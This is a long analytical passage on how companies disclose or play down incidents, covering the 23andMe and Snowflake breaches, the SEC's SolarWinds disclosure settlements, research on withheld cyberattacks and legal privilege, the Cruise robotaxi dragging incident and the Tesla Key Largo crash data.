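23andMe has maintained that it learned of the breach in October 2023, when the attacker advertised the data on Reddit. The two regulators accepted this but found that three earlier events, taken together, should have led the company to discover the attack.

On July 6, someone logged in to a single account more than a million times and crashed the website. At the end of July, the attacker tried to move the genetic profiles in about 400 accounts to other accounts. 23andMe blocked the transfers and made those customers change their passwords, but did not connect the incident to a wider attack. On August 10 and 11, someone wrote to the company claiming to have the data of more than 10 million customers. The security team compared an image posted as proof with real DNA Relatives pages and found no discrepancy, but closed the case on August 18, concluding that the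 claim "looks to have been a hoax".

The team had some reason to doubt the claim. The sender claimed to have 300 terabytes of data, and 23andMe saw no sign that anyone had taken that much. The sample records belonged to people who had chosen to make their information widely visible, including Anne Wojcicki, the chief executive. Thieves do exaggerate, as the seller of the National Public Data files did. But the team could have checked the claim by obtaining some of the data on offer. In October 23andMe hired an outside firm to do that, which confirmed the breach. If the company had done the same in August, it might have stopped the attacker from entering more than 4,000 accounts in September.

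The company's own login records contained a simpler signal. Normally about 80% of login attempts succeeded, but at the height of the attack the share fell to about 70%. Spreading the attempts over thousands of addresses did not hide this drop. 23andMe had the data to notice it but no system to detect it.

The regulators treated password reuse as a known hazard that a company has to plan for, with stronger protection for more sensitive data such as DNA, which nobody can change after a breach. The ICO acknowledged that the law does not require particular measures, such as login histories, but objected that 23andMe's protections were inadequate as a whole. It concluded that mandatory multi-factor authentication could have prevented the breach.

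The ICO fined 23andMe £2.31 million, about £15 for each affected person in the UK. It had proposed £4.59 million, but the company was bankrupt by then, and the ICO took its finances into account. Canada's regulator had no power to impose a similar fine, CP24 (2025) reported. In the United States, a judge gave final approval in January 2026 to a $50 million settlement of most customers' claims, according to Ding (2026), in *California sues 23andMe over alleged ‘lax’ data security*.

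23andMe withheld its forensic report and some of its incident logs from both regulators under legal privilege. This rule lets a client withhold communications with lawyers and some work done for those lawyers from court.

California's complaint contains the most serious allegation about the company's wording. In its October 6 blog post, 23andMe wrote that it had no indication of "a data security incident within our systems". According to the complaint, the attacker contacted the company over the next two days, and 23andMe eventually paid $400,000 in cryptocurrency in return for the attacker destroying the data, revealing the flaws used in the attack and supplying a cover story to make the attack seem less severe. The talks began after the blog post, so they cannot show that the company knew the sentence was false when it first published the post. But the California Attorney General's *Attorney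 General Bonta Sues Chrome Holding Co., Formerly Known as 23andMe* (2026) alleges that 23andMe kept making the same assurance after the attacker had told it about the flaws.

### Snowflake's similar defence

In spring 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to take data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for other businesses. The victims included Ticketmaster and AT&T. In early June, Snowflake said it had found no evidence that a flaw in its platform or a breach of it had caused the thefts, and that the thieves had targeted users without multi-factor authentication. The security firm Mandiant supported this, tracing every case it handled to customers' stolen login details, some of which malware had collected as early as 2020. Mandiant also helped notify about 165 organisations that might have been exposed.

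Snowflake had a better case than 23andMe for blaming its customers. Snowflake's customers were businesses, many with their own security staff, and they could have replaced old passwords or restricted logins to approved networks. They also owed their own customers those precautions.

But Snowflake had made the protection hard to enforce. Individual users had to enrol in multi-factor authentication themselves, and administrators had no built-in setting to require it for everyone. Snowflake added one in July 2024. That autumn it made multi-factor authentication the default for users of newly created accounts, and it later began phasing out password-only logins. The speed of the change suggests that Snowflake could have made it earlier, though improving a default doesn't prove that a company was at fault before.

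Snowflake was right that nobody had broken into its platform and that its customers had left their accounts poorly protected. But its statement left out how much Snowflake's own defaults had contributed. Like 23andMe's DNA relatives, the people who had bought concert tickets or made phone calls could not have protected the data with any password of their own.

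## Four companies penalised for playing down the SolarWinds hack

On October 22, 2024, the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies over what they had told investors about the SolarWinds hack. Two had described cyberattacks only as a general risk, though they knew hackers had already broken into their systems. The other two disclosed the break-in but left out much of what the hackers had accessed. The SEC did not accuse any of the four of publishing a false victim count.

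The campaign began at SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service put malware into a routine software update that thousands of customers installed, then used it to enter some of those customers' systems, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Dismissal of Much of SEC's SolarWinds Complaint Has Potentially Broad Implications* (2024), an account of the SEC's separate case against SolarWinds. The four companies were among the customers. Unisys provides IT services, Avaya sells business phone systems, and Check Point and Mimecast sell security products.

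### What the companies knew and what investors read

The comparison below comes from *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (2024), the SEC's press release, which the breach-news blogger Dissent reposted.

| Company | What it knew | What it told investors | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Hackers had broken in twice and taken gigabytes of data | Cyberattacks were a hypothetical risk | $4 million |
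| Avaya | The hacker had read emails and opened at least 145 files in its cloud storage | The hacker had accessed a "limited number" of emails | $1 million |
| Check Point | The hacker had entered its systems | Generic descriptions of intrusions and their risks | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | What code the hacker had copied, and how many encrypted customer credentials the hacker had reached | An account of the attack without those details | $990,000 |

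Unisys's wording was the most misleading. Listed companies have to describe the risks they face, and they usually say that an attack "could" disrupt the business or expose data. This stays literally true after an attack, since another could follow, but investors take it to mean that nothing has happened yet. The SEC had made the same objection to Yahoo's reports in 2018, when it imposed a much larger penalty of $35 million.

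The SEC blamed Unisys's statements partly on weak procedures for getting information from security staff to the people who write the filings, as it had with Yahoo. This is less sinister than concealment, but managers who never build such procedures also avoid learning some awkward facts.

The wording of Avaya's statement is harder to fault, because "limited" has no fixed meaning and could describe almost any number of emails. But the statement mentioned only email, although Avaya knew that the hacker had also reached the company's files. A reader would have assumed that the hacker had not.

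Mimecast disclosed more than the other three companies. In early 2021 it told investors that the hacker had downloaded a limited number of its source code repositories, and that the stolen code was incomplete and would not be enough to run any part of its service. It did not say what proportion of its code was stolen. According to the SEC's order, the hacker had taken between 50% and 76% of the code for three parts of the product. Mimecast also disclosed that the hacker had reached encrypted customer credentials, but not that these belonged to about 31,000 customers, most of its total.

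Of the four companies, Check Point had the best defence against the SEC's charges. According to CRN's trade news report *Unisys, Check Point, Mimecast, Avaya Fined By SEC Over SolarWinds-Related Breaches*, its chief of staff, Gil Messing, said the company had investigated and found no evidence that the hacker had accessed customer data, code or other sensitive information. If so, the hacker achieved little, and what Check Point left out was mainly the break-in itself. That could still matter to investors, because Check Point sells protection against break-ins.

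Missing evidence does not explain these cases well, because the SEC compared each statement with what the company already knew at the time. The two companies that described their risks in hypothetical or generic terms repeated that wording in annual reports more than a year after learning of the hack. But the settlements establish little about motive, because the SEC charged all four companies with negligence, which doesn't require an intent to deceive, and all four settled without admitting or denying the findings.

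### Did the missing details matter?

Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. Skadden's *Recent SEC Cyber-Related Enforcement Actions Emphasize the Importance of Robust Disclosure Controls* (2024), a law firm's briefing, notes that this was their second dissent from a cybersecurity case in four months. They accused their colleagues of "playing Monday morning quarterback", meaning criticising decisions with the benefit of hindsight. They argued that the SEC had searched old disclosures for omitted details that would not have mattered to a reasonable investor.

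When the SEC adopted its 2023 rule on reporting cyberattacks, it explained that companies should focus on an incident's impact on the business rather than its details, and the dissenters relied on that explanation. They warned that companies would respond to the settlements by padding their filings with trivia to protect themselves. They also thought the SEC could find fault with almost any company's risk section if it expected the section to mention every past event.

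Two SEC officials made the majority's case in a press release the same day. Jorge Tenreiro, acting head of the crypto and cyber unit, said that securities law prohibits half-truths and makes no exception for statements about risk. Sanjay Wadhwa, acting head of enforcement, said the companies had left investors "in the dark about the true scope of the incidents".

Tenreiro's argument deals with part of the objection. A company may have no duty to mention a minor hack, but once it does, it must avoid giving a false impression. However, a half-truth breaks the law only if the missing half is material. The two sides still disagreed about materiality, and the answer differs by company. For Mimecast, percentages of source code add little once investors know that the thief could not run the product with what was taken. The number of customers whose credentials the hacker reached matters more, because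 Mimecast's business depended on those customers trusting it with their email. The dissenters' point about detail barely applies to Unisys, which had left out the intrusions altogether.

The four companies settled, so no judge tested these arguments on their facts. The closest test was the SEC's case against SolarWinds itself. In July 2024 a federal court in New York dismissed most of the SEC's claims, including those about the reports SolarWinds filed just after discovering the hack, Gibson Dunn reported. The court let the SEC continue only with claims about a security statement that SolarWinds had posted on its website in 2017. The judge thought the SEC's case against the early reports relied on hindsight. SolarWinds had filed the first of them within days, when it knew very little, and had made clear that the problem was serious. Its shares fell by about 25% in two days.

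The cases suggest that a company can get details wrong in a quick disclosure without misleading anyone, as long as it makes the seriousness of the incident clear, but that it has much less excuse for wording that hides what it found once it has had months to investigate.

### The SEC since 2024

The four settlements doubled the number of cases the SEC had brought against public companies over cyber disclosures, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Files Actions Against 4 Public Companies for Negligent Cybersecurity Disclosures* (2024). They came near the end of that campaign. Flagstar settled in December 2024, and Ashford, a hotel management company, reached a small settlement in January 2025. The administration changed later that month, and Uyeda became acting chairman of the SEC. Skadden had read the dissent as a preview of how the next SEC would behave.

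In February 2025 the SEC replaced its crypto and cyber unit with one whose priorities include "fraudulent" cybersecurity disclosure by public companies. Fraud normally requires proof that a company meant to deceive or was reckless, so cases like the four above would be hard to bring as fraud. In November 2025 the agency dropped what remained of its case against SolarWinds, but said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

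The disclosure rule has outlasted the enforcement campaign. In May 2025, five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC to repeal the requirement to report a material cyberattack within four business days. Pape (2026) reported in *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* that bank groups were still pressing for repeal in June 2026, while asking Congress to keep a law that lets companies share threat information in confidence. In May 2026 the SEC, now led by Paul Atkins, had proposed broader changes that would let over 80% of public companies disclose less because of their size.

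The banks have a reasonable argument, because hackers who are still inside a network can learn from a public filing what the company has noticed. Criminals have also tried to use the rule for extortion. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to report the attack, though the rule had not yet taken effect. The rule lets the US attorney general authorise a delay for national security or public safety, but few companies can count on getting one.

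Confidential reports would help other banks defend themselves, and regulators would still learn of attacks, but investors and customers would not. Repeal would leave in place the state laws on lost personal data and the newer laws on reporting AI incidents, but neither covers every attack that matters to a company's business. Managers would again make more of the decisions about what to publish, so their incentives matter a good deal.

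### What managers gain by withholding an attack

Attacks that companies successfully hide are difficult to study because they do not appear in any data set. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that listed companies had disclosed voluntarily with attacks they had withheld until someone outside the company discovered them. For each group, they looked at what happened to the share price in the month when investors found out.

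Shares fell by about 3.6% on average when outsiders exposed an attack that the company had withheld, and by about 0.7% when the company itself disclosed the attack. The researchers concluded that managers tend to disclose the milder attacks and withhold the worse ones. They also estimated that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened.

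The threshold arises because staying silent also lowers a company's share price. Investors cannot tell whether a quiet company has been lucky or is hiding an attack, so they value it slightly lower. In a simplified example using the study's figures, if investors think there is a 40% chance of an attack that would cost 3.6% of the company's value, their suspicion alone lowers the price by 0.4 × 3.6% = 1.44%. A manager dealing with an attack that would cost 0.7% therefore does better to disclose it, while one whose attack would cost 3.6% does better to keep quiet. If investors put the chance at only 10%, their suspicion lowers the price by just 0.36%, and even the milder attack is worth hiding.

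This helps to explain why the first news of a serious breach so often comes from outside the company. Managers have the strongest reason to speak when a journalist is already asking questions or a thief has advertised the data. By then, outsiders can check at least part of what the managers say.

The SEC's penalties were small compared with these losses. A $1 billion company that disclosed a serious attack might lose 3.6% of its value, or $36 million. If being caught hiding the attack would cost it the same $36 million plus a $1 million penalty, silence is cheaper on average unless the chance of being caught is above 97%. This result depends heavily on the assumption that investors react to the attack itself and not to the concealment. If half of the 3.6% were punishment for hiding the attack, disclosure would cost only $18 million, and silence would be cheaper only if the chance of being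 caught were below about 49%. Lawsuits and angry customers would make silence less attractive in both cases.

The study can't show which version is closer to the truth, because the withheld attacks may have been worse. The researchers lean towards that explanation, which would mean that much of the gap between 3.6% and 0.7% is unrelated to how the news came out.

The evidence on withheld attacks has other limits. The sample leaves out attacks that nobody has discovered, so if outsiders are more likely to notice large attacks, the withheld group will look more severe than hidden attacks are in general. A company that said nothing may not have known about the attack, as Yahoo apparently did not know of the 2013 theft until the police brought it the files. The study covers companies that hid an attack completely, so it does not directly measure what Avaya and Mimecast did, which was to disclose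 an attack but leave out its extent. The same incentive ought to apply, because the details left out are the ones that would lower the price.

In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant trading by managers in their own companies' shares before news of an attack came out, in cases where the company had withheld it. Managers were less likely to trade on the information where state law clearly required them to report the attack. This is some evidence for strict reporting rules over discretion, and it suggests that a few managers had a personal as well as a corporate interest in the timing of disclosure.

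### Lawyers and the missing written report

Companies can also avoid awkward disclosures by putting little in writing. After a serious breach, an American company often calls its lawyers first and has them hire the technical investigators, partly to bring the investigation under legal privilege. 23andMe used this privilege to withhold its forensic report from two regulators.

In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods examined how this affects the investigation. According to Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022), a news report on an earlier version of the work, they and their colleagues held 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. Interviewees said some lawyers told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's defences, limited their direct contact with the client's staff, and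 kept the findings from most of the people who ran the network.

*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion study, drew on the same number of expert interviews and checked its findings in an online workshop. It reports that lawyers often advise investigators not to produce a formal report or write down the steps needed to fix the problem. This discourages root-cause analysis, which traces an incident back to the weakness that allowed it. Investigators can contain an attack without explaining it, and an explanation that names an ignored warning or a postponed repair would help a claimant's lawyer.

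Court decisions have given lawyers reason to worry. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing the bank a copy of Mandiant's report on its 2019 breach. The bank's lawyers had directed the work, but the court found that Capital One would have commissioned much the same report for ordinary business reasons. The bank had also shared it with about 50 employees and four regulators. A cautious lawyer might respond by commissioning less writing and showing it to fewer people, even though the employees who read such reports are often the ones who could prevent the next breach.

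Lawyers also give a more principled defence. *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response*, a guide by the law firm Shumaker, argues that privilege allows frank analysis while the facts are still unclear, and that opponents who obtain an early note in a lawsuit can take it out of context. It insists that the aim is not to hide bad facts. The worry about early notes is fair, because investigators' first guesses are often wrong and a jury might treat a discarded theory as a confession. Privilege also protects communications rather than facts, so a regulator can still ask a company what happened. But if nobody has written the analysis, the company's staff will understand the incident less well and it will be less able to answer.

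Schwarcz and colleagues also mention a more cynical explanation, that stressing confidentiality helps lawyers keep control of profitable work. Some of their interviewees have a financial interest too, since forensic firms earn money from the reports that lawyers discourage and so have reason to complain. The researchers also interviewed lawyers and insurers, which makes the findings more credible. Interviews can show that a practice exists and how people justify it, but not how many companies follow it or how many later breaches it causes.

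They propose making investigations more confidential, so that companies can more safely put findings in writing, and requiring companies to collect and share forensic evidence. A company would then no longer have to choose between a candid report that might lose it a lawsuit and no report at all. Claimants would lose some evidence, and whether the change was worthwhile would depend on how strictly regulators enforced the new duties.

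This practice makes the familiar phrase "We have no evidence that customer data was taken" less reassuring in a first report. The phrase is reassuring if investigators have looked thoroughly and recorded what they found. If lawyers told them to stop once the attack was over, it can be true and still give readers little reason to think that no data was taken.

### Does early disclosure pay?

Some research, however, suggests that a company can benefit from revealing bad news about itself before someone else does, which psychologists call "stealing thunder". In a 2005 experiment by Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen, participants read news stories about a company in a crisis. They found the company more credible when it had revealed the problem itself than when the news came from another party, and those who found it more credible also tended to think the crisis less severe.

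The experiment supports early disclosure, but it compares a company that speaks first with one that somebody else exposes. A manager deciding whether to speak also considers the chance that nobody will ever find out. The participants also have no money invested in the company and no data at risk.

Investors' behaviour is less encouraging. Tosun found in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* that share returns drop when companies publicly disclose a hack for the first time. The market reaction was short-lived, although the attacks affected companies' policies for up to five years. Kasznik and Lev studied large earnings disappointments in the 1990s and found that companies which warned investors in advance suffered bigger total falls in their share price than companies which kept quiet. The companies that gave warnings may have had more lasting problems, and the study of withheld attacks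 has a similar difficulty. Still, the result would not have encouraged a finance director who knew of it to speak early.

The cost of a later correction is harder to establish. The 3.6% fall is the nearest available figure, but it measures the effect of discovering a hidden attack, not of correcting an understated one, and it combines the cost of concealment with the cost of the attack. A better study would compare companies that disclosed the full extent of a breach at once with companies that had breaches of similar size but raised their estimates later. It would track their share prices and customer losses over the following year. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's collection of notices could supply many of the cases.

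Until someone does that work, the case for disclosing early is strongest when the facts are likely to come out anyway. A company whose stolen data is already on sale has little to gain from a low first estimate. When the only evidence is in the company's own logs, the financial argument for candour is much weaker, and legal duties and outside access to the records matter more.

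## The Cruise robotaxi crash of October 2023

Cruise, a San Francisco company about 80% owned by General Motors (GM), ran a driverless taxi service. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in the city hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first account correctly said that the human driver had started the crash, but it left out the dragging, which Cruise's own software had caused.

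The events are unusually well documented because Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with officials and the press, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to explain the car's behaviour. Cruise filed both reports with a state regulator, with the engineering report redacted (Cruise, 2024).

### Why the car moved again

The pedestrian was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal and had paused in the lane next to the Cruise car when a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. About three seconds later the Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel ran over her. The car braked to a stop, but less than a tenth of a second later it moved again, reaching 7.7 mph with her underneath.

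Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a collision partly according to which side of the car took the impact. The software determined the side from the last tracked position of the object it had hit. But the pedestrian was so low and close that the car's lidar, which maps the surroundings with lasers, could detect only her raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but because it treated this as a side collision, it looked for a place to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error marked the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the car kept going.

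The car stopped after 20 feet only because its sensors detected one wheel turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise it could have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent found no hardware or software faults, which points to a weakness in the design. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

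Exponent was more lenient about the first impact, which it thought might have been unavoidable. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman (2024) pointed to data in the same report showing that the car would have missed the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 21.5 feet ahead. A car braking hard (at 0.8 g) from 18.4 mph needs about 14 feet to stop, which leaves roughly a quarter of a second to react. The Cruise car took about half a second. Koopman also noted that the car had sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane a few seconds earlier, although California law tells drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks. When Cruise released the two reports in January 2024, it still wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her".

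### What Cruise knew in the first ten hours

Contractors saw the first signs of the dragging. Remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car within seconds of the crash. According to notes of later interviews, one said "you could see and hear the bumps" and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them, and Fortune (2024) reported that it was still unclear exactly what the remote team saw. In San Francisco, a contractor found blood and skin two or three car lengths from where the car had stopped. His photographs were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. Cruise did not interview the remote contractors until October 10.

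Managers were focused on correcting the impression that the Cruise car had caused the whole crash, which readers would have got because early news stories and a fire department statement had not mentioned the Nissan. Within minutes Cruise had a 14-second video that proved otherwise, but the video ended before the dragging. At 12:16 a.m. the communications staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The press statement that Cruise posted at 12:53 a.m. also left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that the people who wrote these texts did not yet know about it.

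At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director worked out from the car's data that it had moved with the pedestrian underneath, and told colleagues in a chat channel with 77 members. More than 100 people discussed the dragging in a crisis meeting at 6:00 a.m., and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. Between those two discussions, staff received a 45-second video that showed the whole incident. The video had been available since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system had not notified anyone.

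The leaders then considered correcting the press statement. One participant recalled deciding that "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". Another employee wrote that the leaders were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". Well into the afternoon, staff kept showing reporters a video that ended at the impact and telling them that the car had come to a "complete stop", although it had stopped for only about a twentieth of a second.

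Missing evidence can therefore explain why the company's public account was incomplete for the first six hours, although better communication with the contractors would have shortened that period. After 6:45 a.m., the company's leaders knew that this account was incomplete and that their statement for reporters was misleading.

### What Cruise told officials

| Date and time | Audience | What Cruise showed or told them |
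|---|---|---|
| October 3, morning | Mayor's office | The full video over a poor connection, with no mention of the dragging |
| 10:30 a.m. | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency | A video that cut out before the dragging, with no mention of it |
| 11:30 a.m. | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars | A video whose length is in dispute, with no mention of the dragging |
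| About 12:30 p.m. | California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides | A phone call, with no mention of the dragging |
| 1:40 p.m. | NHTSA | An uploaded copy of the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | A written crash report that left out the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, played clearly, and answers to questions about the dragging |
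| October 10 or 11 | NHTSA | A second written report, with "no updates" |
| October 13 | DMV | An uploaded copy of the full video |
| October 19 | Utilities commission | The full video, and a written answer that mentioned pulling over but not the dragging |
| October 24 | Public | A blog post acknowledging that the car had pulled the pedestrian forward about 20 feet |
| November 3 | NHTSA | The first written crash report to include the dragging |

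Cruise planned to let the video "speak for itself" in the meetings and wait for questions. This worked in the 3:30 p.m. meeting, when city officials watched the video several times and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. Two of the four Cruise employees there were also seeing the full video for the first time, and one described the car's second movement as a "jolt of lightning".

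Earlier in the day, the engineering director had been playing the video from home over a bad connection. Most of the Cruise staff at the DMV meeting recalled showing the full video, but DMV officials and one Cruise employee recalled that it ended when the car first stopped. A forensic check of the director's computer could not establish which version was shown. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played or tried to play the full video, but said the dispute didn't matter because nobody from Cruise had told the DMV about the dragging.

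Cruise's call to the utilities commission may have misled the regulator. In *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*, Kong (2023), the commission analyst who took the call, swore that the Cruise employee told her the car had stopped immediately after the collision, and that he did not offer her a video. He remembered offering one, and internal messages from before the dispute support him. If she is right about what he said about the car stopping, Cruise gave the regulator the same misleading claim it was giving reporters.

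The public learned of the dragging from Forbes, not from Cruise. On October 5, a Forbes reporter asked Cruise about a local politician's claim that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise decided not to answer because it wanted to avoid another round of news stories, and Forbes published the claim the next day.

### The written crash report

Companies that operate driverless cars have to report certain crashes to NHTSA within a day and give "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on the form. Cruise had a paralegal write the report. He did not know about the dragging and left it out, then sent his draft to several colleagues for approval.

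The deputy general counsel knew about the dragging. According to notes from a preparatory meeting that morning, she had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly" and said Cruise would need to explain it. Colleagues editing the draft changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody raised the dragging. Koopman points out that she and the communications director both approved a version that left it out.

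The second report seems to have resulted from a misunderstanding. The paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, and in particular about the pedestrian. A colleague answered no, meaning only that he had no news of her health. The paralegal took the answer to cover the whole incident and filed the report without a lawyer's review.

A Cruise lawyer later drafted a defence of the first report, arguing that its purpose was only to notify NHTSA of the crash and that Cruise had already shown the agency the full video. Quinn Emanuel could not reconcile the first argument with the wording of the form. The second was partly wrong, because the video had cut out during the meeting. But SFist (2024) reported that Cruise uploaded a complete copy about an hour before it filed the report, and that NHTSA discovered the omission by watching it. The upload makes it unlikely that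 Cruise was determined to hide the dragging from NHTSA.

### Did Cruise intend to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel examined more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 people and found that the evidence to date did not establish that anyone at Cruise had tried to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, a fixation on correcting the media story, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a lack of coordination. Different employees attended different meetings, nobody was in overall charge, and the chief legal officer said he did not know about the dragging when he went into the DMV meeting.

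Quinn Emanuel's best argument against deliberate concealment was that Cruise would have gained little by hiding the dragging from one agency on the day it sent the video to another. But two employees told the investigators they had heard that a colleague was relieved after the DMV meeting, and one recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel reasoned that relief after the meeting does not prove there was a plan to hide the dragging. That is fair, but anyone who realised that the officials had missed the dragging could have told them about it that afternoon.

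Cruise paid for the review, according to *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024). The law firm's clients were Cruise and GM. Smith (2024) observed in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the review quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not describe GM's. The firm also did not interview the regulators. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Even so, the review published embarrassing messages and severely criticised senior executives. It also put its findings in writing, which lawyers often discourage after a data breach.

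Prosecutors reached a harsher conclusion about intent. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The company agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if it met their conditions. Cruise's admission makes it hard to treat Quinn Emanuel's finding as conclusive, although a company may accept such a charge to avoid a trial, and the announcement names no employee who had that intent.

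There is less to dispute about Cruise's dealings with the press, because its leaders discussed whether to correct the record and decided against it. The head of communications argued that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". That may be legally correct, but Cruise was already talking to reporters and giving them a false impression.

Cruise also had a lot to lose that day, because it wanted to expand in San Francisco and the DMV's director was due at its offices on October 3 to discuss the expansion.

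### What blaming the other driver left out

Cruise was justified in pointing out the Nissan driver's role, since the early news stories were wrong and the police considered that driver, who fled, "most at fault". But the driver's conduct explains only how the pedestrian came to be in front of the Cruise car, not why the car drove on with her underneath.

Cruise could have foreseen that other people's accidents would sometimes end up in its cars' path, even if this particular sequence was rare. Only Cruise could have prevented the second movement, in which the car dragged the pedestrian, and it told NHTSA in November that a software update would have kept the car still. Cruise also had the video. Its blog post of October 24 finally mentioned the dragging, but added that, in a simulation, a Cruise car in the Nissan's place would have avoided the pedestrian. That may be true, but it compares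 Cruise's car with the Nissan's driver and has no bearing on the dragging.

The omission affected safety as well as Cruise's reputation, because other Cruise cars had the same flaw. On the afternoon of October 3, engineers asked whether the company should take its fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record, and the cars kept running for three more weeks. A regulator that knew only about the Nissan had no reason to question that decision.

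The software engineer Dan Luu, who summarised the review, argues that such behaviour is normal in the technology industry and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been. He thinks it conflicts with the stricter culture of safety-critical engineering. If he is right, other AI developers may handle their first reports similarly, but with fewer regulators asking for the underlying evidence.

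### The penalties and the end of Cruise

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise halted driverless operations everywhere within days and recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, and in December it cut 24% of its workforce.

The fines were small by comparison. The California Public Utilities Commission ordered Cruise to answer allegations that it had withheld information and made misleading public comments. Claims Journal (2024) reported that Cruise offered $75,000 and eventually paid $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it had withheld information. SFist reported that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation and that Cruise paid the pedestrian $8 million. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise paid another $1.5 million in September 2024.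 It also added missing details to its reports on four other crashes, all at low speed and without severe injuries.

Including the criminal fine, the penalties came to about $2.1 million. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could not run its business in California without them. Its dependence on the permits gave Cruise a stronger reason for candour than most companies have, but its leaders seem not to have recognised this until the DMV acted.

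GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The crash and its aftermath had kept Cruise's driverless taxis off the road for much of the previous year, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to GM's decision.

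## Tesla Autopilot and the Key Largo crash data

On the night of April 25, 2019, a Tesla Model S went through a T-junction near Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and badly injuring him. The Tesla's driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed, and had bent down to pick up a dropped phone. Tesla maintained that he alone was to blame. The car had sent Tesla a detailed record of the crash within moments, but the victims' lawyers did not obtain it for five and a half years.

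### What the driver and the car did

McGee blamed himself from the start. "Oh my God, I wasn't looking," he told the emergency operator, and he told police that he had dropped his phone and run the stop sign. He later accepted that he could have avoided the crash. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

McGee had also pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that type of road. About 66 seconds before the crash, a dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would not brake, but the car kept steering itself.

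The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists these facts and others less favourable to Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and did not brake. The parties dispute whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but let drivers turn it on anywhere, including on this unlit two-lane road.

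Tesla's records also showed that McGee misused the system. In three months of owning the car, he received 23 "strikeouts", which the car issues when a driver keeps ignoring warnings to pay attention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. He had already received one strikeout on the trip that ended in the crash.

### How the crash record disappeared

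After a serious crash, a Tesla packages its camera footage and other data into a file the company calls a snapshot. Tesla can use the snapshot to make a video showing what the car detected and what it planned to do. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that McGee's car uploaded its snapshot immediately and Tesla's servers confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

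About two months later, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two computers from the wreck to a Tesla service centre, where one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged a meeting. One ran the car's touchscreen, and the other ran Autopilot and still held the deleted snapshot. A technician copied some data from the touchscreen computer to a thumb drive. Riso testified that the technician told him the data was corrupted before handing the drive back. The technician swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla later withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Switching it on could start automatic updates that overwrote the snapshot.

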